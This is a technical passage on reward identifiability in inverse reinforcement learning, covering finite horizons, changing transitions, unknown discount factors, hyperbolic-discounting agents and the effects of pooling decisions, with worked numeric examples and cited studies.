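γ(P_t f)(s,a) − γ̃(P̃_t f)(s,a)

to be the same for every action in each state. If only constant functions f meet this requirement, φ_{t+1} is constant. It follows that φ_t and φ̃_t also differ by at most a constant, and we can repeat the argument one step earlier. Since the potentials are equal at time T, the argument covers the whole episode. If the transitions do not change over time, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for episodes of at least two decisions.

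The two policies determine the rewards except for a bonus for each starting state at the first decision, and a separate constant added to each later running reward and to the terminal reward. The same ambiguities remain for a state-only reward and a single agent, and none of them affects behaviour in any other environment with episodes of the same fixed length.

In the two-state example, suppose g = 0 and a second agent's switches fail half the time. Let x be the immediate advantage of switching from L at the first decision, and let Δ be how much more R is worth than L at the second decision. The log-odds of switching are x + Δ for the first agent and x + Δ/2 for the second. If the true reward is the original one, the analyst observes log-odds of 1 and 0.5, so Δ = 1 and x = 0. The analyst can therefore rule out the myopic reward, which has x = 1 and Δ = 0, without assuming that the reward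 is stationary.

### When more environments do not help

Some parts of a reward cannot be inferred no matter how many agents the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, which evolves independently of the agent's actions, like the weather. An agent may enjoy sunny days, but since it cannot bring them about, the enjoyment has no effect on its choices.

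For the same reason, this ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues show that behaviour in a third environment can be predicted if and only if observing an agent there would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They test this in a 100-cell grid where wind can push the agent in four directions. The reward is never fully identified, but after four environments with different wind patterns, further ones give no more information about it, and the inferred reward gives the right policy under a new pattern.

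Their second test is a model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks. With 400 states, identifying the reward would require a rank of 799, but the two observed environments give only 552. The inferred reward still predicts the firm's behaviour when the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.02 or 0.04. The reward can be identified exactly if it is assumed to be a weighted sum of three known features.

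### Transitions that change during an episode

Rolland and colleagues remark that one agent can take the place of several if its environment changes while its reward stays the same. In a finite episode, a single change can be enough. For example, when the chessboard piece must move one square at every step, no number of decisions reveals how black squares compare with white ones. If it may also stay put at the next-to-last decision, it can choose the colour of the square on which it makes its last decision, and that choice reveals the difference. With a known terminal reward, this change makes a stationary reward identifiable up to a constant.

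Transitions that change over time can reveal an unknown terminal reward. With constant transitions, a time-constant potential φ changes the reward by the same amount, φ − γPφ, at every step, so a stationary reward stays stationary. If the transitions change, this term generally changes too, which makes the reward non-stationary.

Suppose the two-state agent makes three decisions, and switching fails half the time at the last one only. Under the original reward with g = 0, it heads for R with probabilities 0.731, 0.731 and 0.5. An analyst who assumes g(R) = −1 can find a stationary reward that fits the last two decisions, but that reward gives a probability of 0.818 at the first. A stationary reward can fit all three decisions only if the terminal rewards in L and R are equal.

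### Unknown discount factors and horizons

A wrong discount factor can make a prediction wrong even when the prediction does not otherwise require the true reward. As shown earlier, a reward of 1 in R with γ = 1 and a reward of 2 in R with γ = 0.5 produce the same two-state policy. Adding a bonus of 1 for making the second decision in R raises the log-odds of going to R at the first decision to 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the predicted probabilities are 88% and 82%.

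Observing agents with different discount factors can help identify their reward if they share one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested every combination of discount factors on a grid with steps of 0.01, using exact policies and an infinite horizon in three small environments. With three agents, only the true discount factors allowed a common reward to fit. With two agents in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors had a reward that fitted perfectly, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With n states and m actions, each further agent adds nm equations but only n unknown soft values and one unknown discount factor, so wrong combinations become harder to fit. An algorithm may still fail to find the right values. One of the paper's methods, designed for agents that simply maximise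 reward, recovered the order of the three discount factors but not their sizes.

For imitation, a discount factor lower than the expert's true one may work better. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used two methods to fit rewards to small samples from experts whose discount factor was 0.99. They tested two grid tasks and two tasks in which rewards depend on nearby objects, with ten random environments for each task. For each sample, they tried 20 lower discount factors, fitting a reward to 80% of the data and testing its policy on the rest. In all four tasks and with both methods, the policy closest to the expert's came from a discount factor below 0.99.

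Xu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A lower discount factor reduces overfitting by allowing fewer possible policies, but it also ignores rewards that matter to the expert. Their error bound has one term for each effect, but it is too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. If the analyst uses 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times the maximum reward per step, although no policy can fall short by more than 100 times that amount. The evidence for a shorter horizon therefore comes mainly from the experiments, which count the states where the fitted policy and the expert choose different actions in the same environment. A discount factor that does well on this measure need not be the expert's own, and the reward fitted with it may fail elsewhere.

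### Agents whose preferences change with delay

People often seem to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+kt). Such an agent can change its mind as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

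What the agent does depends on how it handles this conflict. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership.

Skalse and Abate study versions of these agents that choose better actions with higher probability. For the naive and sophisticated versions, the policy again leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward, but the effect of changing these numbers has no simple formula and must be computed backwards from the end of the episode. They also prove that this ambiguity prevents predictions under most other discount functions. If some action affects the next state and the new discount function weights the next step differently from the original, then any reward that fits the observed policy has an alternative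 that also fits it but leads to different behaviour under the new function.

Skalse and Abate leave the resolute agent as an open problem because its policy depends on time. Their resolute agent values each action as if all later choices will be exactly optimal. The methods for finite horizons apply directly to a resolute agent that is soft-optimal at every step. If rewards and entropy at time t both have weight d(t), the agent behaves as if its discount factor at that step were γ_t = d(t+1)/d(t). The backward recursion works as before, and two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by φ_t − γ_t P_t φ_{t+1}.

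With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, γ_t is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. These changes help the analyst in the same way as changes in the transitions. In the two-state example, three decisions are then enough to determine a stationary reward and an unknown terminal reward, each up to a constant. However, the analyst must know the discount function and know that the agent is resolute.

### Pooling decisions from different times

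Fitting one stationary policy to all of a finite-horizon agent's decisions averages over different amounts of time left. The average also depends on where the episodes start. The table shows the pooled frequencies for the two-decision agent with the original reward.

| Starting state | Switches when in L | Stays when in R |
|---|---|---|
| Always L | 68% | 50% |
| L or R, equally often | 65% | 59% |
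| Always R | 50% | 63% |

At each decision, the agent's preference for R is equally strong in both states. Pooling the decisions hides this because the two states appear in different proportions at the two times. From the first row alone, an analyst might conclude that the agent wants to reach R but does not care about staying there, while the third row suggests the opposite. Pooling would also lead the analyst to reject a state-only reward, which requires equal log-odds in L and R, even though the true reward is state-only.

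The distortion shrinks in long episodes. In this example, only the last decision differs from the others, so with 100 decisions the pooled frequencies are close to 73% in both states. But pooling then hides the last decision, which is the evidence that distinguishes a reward for being in R from a reward for choosing to go there. The pooled frequencies are therefore as ambiguous as the policy of an agent with an infinite horizon.

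An analyst who believes the reward is stationary can still combine data from all time steps by fitting the reward itself with maximum likelihood, because the backward recursion turns each candidate reward into a separate policy for each time step.
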